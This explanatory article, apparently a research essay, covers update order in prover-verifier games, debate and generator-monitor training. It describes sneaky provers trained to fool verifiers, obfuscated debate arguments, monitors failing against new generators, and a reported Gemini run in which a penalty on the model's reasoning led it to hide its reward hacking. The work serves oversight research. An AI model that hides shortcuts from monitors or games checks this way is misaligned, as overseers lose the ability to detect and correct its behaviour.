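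1. A small verifier learns to rank correct solutions above incorrect ones, using solutions from the starting prover and from the provers of earlier rounds.
2. A larger prover trains against the frozen verifier. In its "helpful" role, it earns reward for correct solutions that convince the verifier. In its "sneaky" role, it earns reward for incorrect ones that do.

Both models return to their starting weights at the beginning of every round, and only the verifier's mix of training data changes. Each verifier therefore learns from the mistakes that fooled earlier verifiers. This gives it some of a leader's ability to anticipate the other model's response, because it has examples of how provers responded to earlier verifiers, though none of how the next prover will respond to it.

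The verifiers became harder to fool. When the researchers attacked each one with new provers trained only to be sneaky, the provers needed more training steps to succeed against later verifiers. After the initial round, no attack succeeded within 8,000 steps against a verifier with a hundredth of the prover's compute. A verifier with a thousandth of the prover's compute remained vulnerable until round 4.

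The helpful prover's accuracy also rose over the rounds, but it stayed below that of a prover trained only for correct answers. Kirchner and colleagues call this difference a "legibility tax", meaning the accuracy lost in making solutions that others can check.

To measure that benefit, they gave people 45 seconds to judge each solution and collected 15,983 judgements from 75 contractors, leaving out four who did no better than chance. People became faster and more accurate at judging the helpful prover's solutions as training progressed. By the end, its solutions were as easy to check as those of the starting model and were correct much more often. When the prover trained for correctness alone, its solutions became harder for people to check.

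Training also made the sneaky prover's mistakes harder for people to spot. That finding is less certain because it comes from a pilot with ten contractors, who saw the rounds in order over a month and may have improved with practice or grown tired.

The verifier's size and the reward both mattered. Training was unstable when the verifier had a ten-thousandth of the prover's budget, and the verifier didn't become more robust when the budgets were equal. A reward that put correctness ahead of convincing the verifier worked worse. The researchers suspect that this reward led the helpful and sneaky roles to develop different writing styles, which the verifier could learn to recognize without checking the mathematics.

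Every round trained the verifier before the prover, so the experiment doesn't show how much the order contributed. The reset weights and the growing collection of old mistakes may have mattered more.

### Checking full proofs

In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) also trained the verifier before the generator, this time for complete mathematical proofs. The verifier lists the problems it finds in a proof and scores it 0, 0.5 or 1. At first, it learns from mathematicians' scores. The generator starts from the trained verifier's weights and earns reward for proofs that the verifier scores highly and for judging its own proofs accurately. From the second iteration on, the verifier starts from a model that can both write and check proofs.

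A verifier could earn full reward by scoring a bad proof correctly while inventing the problems it reported. To prevent this, the researchers trained a "meta-verifier" to check whether the reported problems exist. Its average rating of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the verifier's scores remained as accurate as before. The meta-verifier supplied both the reward and this rating, so part of the increase may come from the verifier learning what the meta-verifier rates highly.

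As the generator improves, its mistakes become harder to find, and the verifier needs new labelled proofs. In the last two iterations, the researchers produced these labels automatically. The verifier examined each proof many times, and the meta-verifier checked any problems the verifier reported. If enough of the analyses that gave the lowest score passed that check, the proof received that score. If no analysis found a real problem, the proof counted as correct. The researchers discarded the remaining proofs or sent them to experts.

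Repeated checking catches mistakes that the verifier can sometimes detect. If it has a 10% chance of finding a mistake each time, 64 independent attempts will all miss it only about 0.1% of the time. But if it can never detect a certain mistake, extra attempts don't help, and training on the false label makes the next verifier accept the same mistake. Reward models trained on their own labels have the same problem.

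Shao and colleagues report that the automatic labels agreed well with expert judgement. Experts also graded the final model's proofs, which solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition. These results are good evidence that the whole system works, but they don't isolate the effect of training the verifier first.

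### When one model plays both debaters

In debate, the judge often isn't updated during training, so the question is which of the two debaters should adapt to the other. In the experiment by Kenton and colleagues, the debaters shared one set of weights, so neither could commit to a strategy while the other adapted.

Sharing weights can also make opposing updates cancel. In the contest over xy, suppose a single number θ plays both roles, so x = y = θ. One role's update lowers θ by ηθ and the other's raises it by ηθ, so θ never moves if the updates are simultaneous. If they alternate, θ becomes θ(1 − η) and then θ(1 − η)(1 + η), which is 1% closer to the equilibrium at zero after each round when η = 0.1.

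A language model can behave differently depending on which role its prompt assigns, so the cancellation is usually only partial, but the roles may still interfere. Kirchner and colleagues found that the helpful prover's accuracy fell towards the end of each round, and suggest this could be because it shared weights with the sneaky prover. A trainer who wants one debater to lead can freeze a copy of the model for that role, or use two separate models.

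### A debate in which the critic adapts

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes a debate with unequal roles, designed to prevent "obfuscated arguments", in which a dishonest debater splits an easy question into parts so hard that neither side can find the false one. For example, a debater might claim that a large number is prime, divide its possible factors into ranges and claim that no range contains a factor. A quick test can show that the number isn't prime, so both debaters know that one of the claims about the ranges is false, but neither can tell which.

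In their protocol, a prover splits the question into subclaims, and an estimator gives the probability that each is true. The prover then picks a subclaim and argues that its probability is too high or too low. They repeat the process on that subclaim until they reach a question simple enough for a person to judge. The prover earns reward only if it correctly identifies the direction of the estimator's errors, so it gains little from a flaw it can't locate.

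The guarantee of correct answers applies to a Stackelberg equilibrium in which the prover leads and the estimator follows. The proof builds the estimator by querying a fixed prover many times, until that prover can't distinguish the estimates from the truth. If the prover then changes, it may be able to exploit the old estimates, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend several estimator updates for each prover update. Because the debaters' rewards are exact opposites, these extra estimator updates are a sound way to approximate the prover's leadership.

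Anil and colleagues favour the reverse order, but the two games produce the final answer differently. In the prover-verifier game, the verifier decides the answer, so it has to withstand any prover. In the debate, the scoring rules and the human judge are already in place, and the estimator only has to expose the errors of the prover it faces.

The guarantee also requires that the prover can answer every subclaim that arises and that the argument is stable. An argument is ρ-stable if its conclusion has at most a probability ρε of being wrong whenever each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong. If two-thirds of studies support a drug, the claim that most of them do has ρ = 4. A conclusion that needs ten separate facts to be true has ρ = 10, so a 1% chance of error in each could mean a 10% chance of error overall. The protocol may reject a correct argument that isn't stable, which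 is safe but makes the protocol less useful.

Stability also determines how close training has to get to equilibrium. Suppose ρ = 4 and the debate goes down three levels. To guarantee correct answers more than 95% of the time, the theorem requires each debater to be within about 0.00004 of its best achievable reward, on a scale where the last round is worth up to 1. Neural networks are unlikely to reach that accuracy, and noise in the rewards would make it hard to confirm that they had. The theorem therefore supports the choice of roles better than it supports any specific training run.

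Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend their update schedule on theoretical grounds and don't test it. Kenton and colleagues compare training with and without a critic, which doesn't isolate the effect of update order. A direct test would give the critic one, five or twenty updates for each update of the debater it criticizes, and measure the judge's accuracy at each ratio.

### Why an old test doesn't cover a new generator

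The missed-harm rate is a coupled constraint, so a new generator can break the limit even if the monitor passed its last test. Suppose harmful outputs come in two types, A and B. The old monitor misses 5% of type A and 60% of type B. The old generator produces harmful text 10% of the time, and 90% of that text is type A. The missed-harm rate is then 1.05%, within a 2% limit.

A new generator produces harmful text only 6% of the time, but 70% of that text is type B. Its missed-harm rate with the old monitor is 2.61%, which exceeds the limit. The share of outputs that are harmful and flagged falls from 8.95% to 3.39%, so a developer who looked only at the flags would think safety had greatly improved.

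*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, October 2026) describes a real case of this kind at Google, in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning during a training run. Over the run, terms related to reward hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but signs of hacking in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. These figures are from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026).

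If the 26% rise reflects the number of hacks, then for every 100 hacks at the start there were 126 at the end. Unmentioned hacks rose from about 11 to 46, while mentioned hacks fell only from about 89 to 80. The same monitor, if it caught every mentioned hack and no others, would have missed about four times as many hacks at the end as at the start.

This was a small run and not part of any production model. In a comparable run without the penalty on reasoning, the model kept mentioning hacks at roughly the same rate, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the change. Google cites the result as an example of why it doesn't penalize its models' reasoning.

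The result also shows that committing first is not enough, because the leader's rule must still work after the follower has adapted. The penalty stayed fixed while the model adapted to it, as in a game where the verifier leads. But the penalty depended on what the model wrote about its shortcuts, so the model could avoid it by changing what it wrote and still take the shortcuts.

### Updating, retesting and releasing

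A developer can restore the guarantee by testing the exact pair of models that will go into use:

1. Keep the old pair in service while the new generator trains, then freeze the new generator.
2. Collect its outputs and have people or another trusted source label the harmful ones, including those that the monitor didn't flag.
3. Retrain the monitor on some of these outputs if necessary, then freeze it too.
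4. Measure the missed-harm rate on outputs that played no part in training, and accept the pair only if the rate is below the limit with enough confidence.
5. Release the two models together, and repeat the test whenever either one changes.

The monitor adapts last because it can then learn from what the new generator actually writes.

Sometimes a developer can't replace both models at once. The temporary pair of one old model and one new one then needs a test too, by the induction argument for checked turn-taking. Suppose the retrained monitor in the example misses 10% of type A and 20% of type B.

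| | Old monitor | New monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Old generator | 1.05% | 1.10% |
| New generator | 2.61% | 1.02% |

The starting pair and the final pair are both within the 2% limit. Installing the new monitor first keeps the temporary pair within it, at 1.10%, but installing the new generator first pushes that pair over the limit. The generator trained first here, so the safe release order can differ from the training order. Installing the monitor first isn't always safe, because a monitor retrained only on new outputs might get worse at catching the old ones, so the developer also has to test the new monitor with the old generator.

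Stricter limits require much larger tests. If a test of 3,000 outputs finds no missed harm, the developer can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 0.1%. Showing with the same confidence that it is below 0.01% takes about 30,000 outputs with no missed harm.

The developer can also use Anil and colleagues' stress test by freezing the monitor and training a separate generator against it in a closed test environment. A monitor that fails will probably need retraining soon. If it passes, it may stay reliable for longer, but the next generator still needs its own test because it may change in ways the stress test didn't cover.
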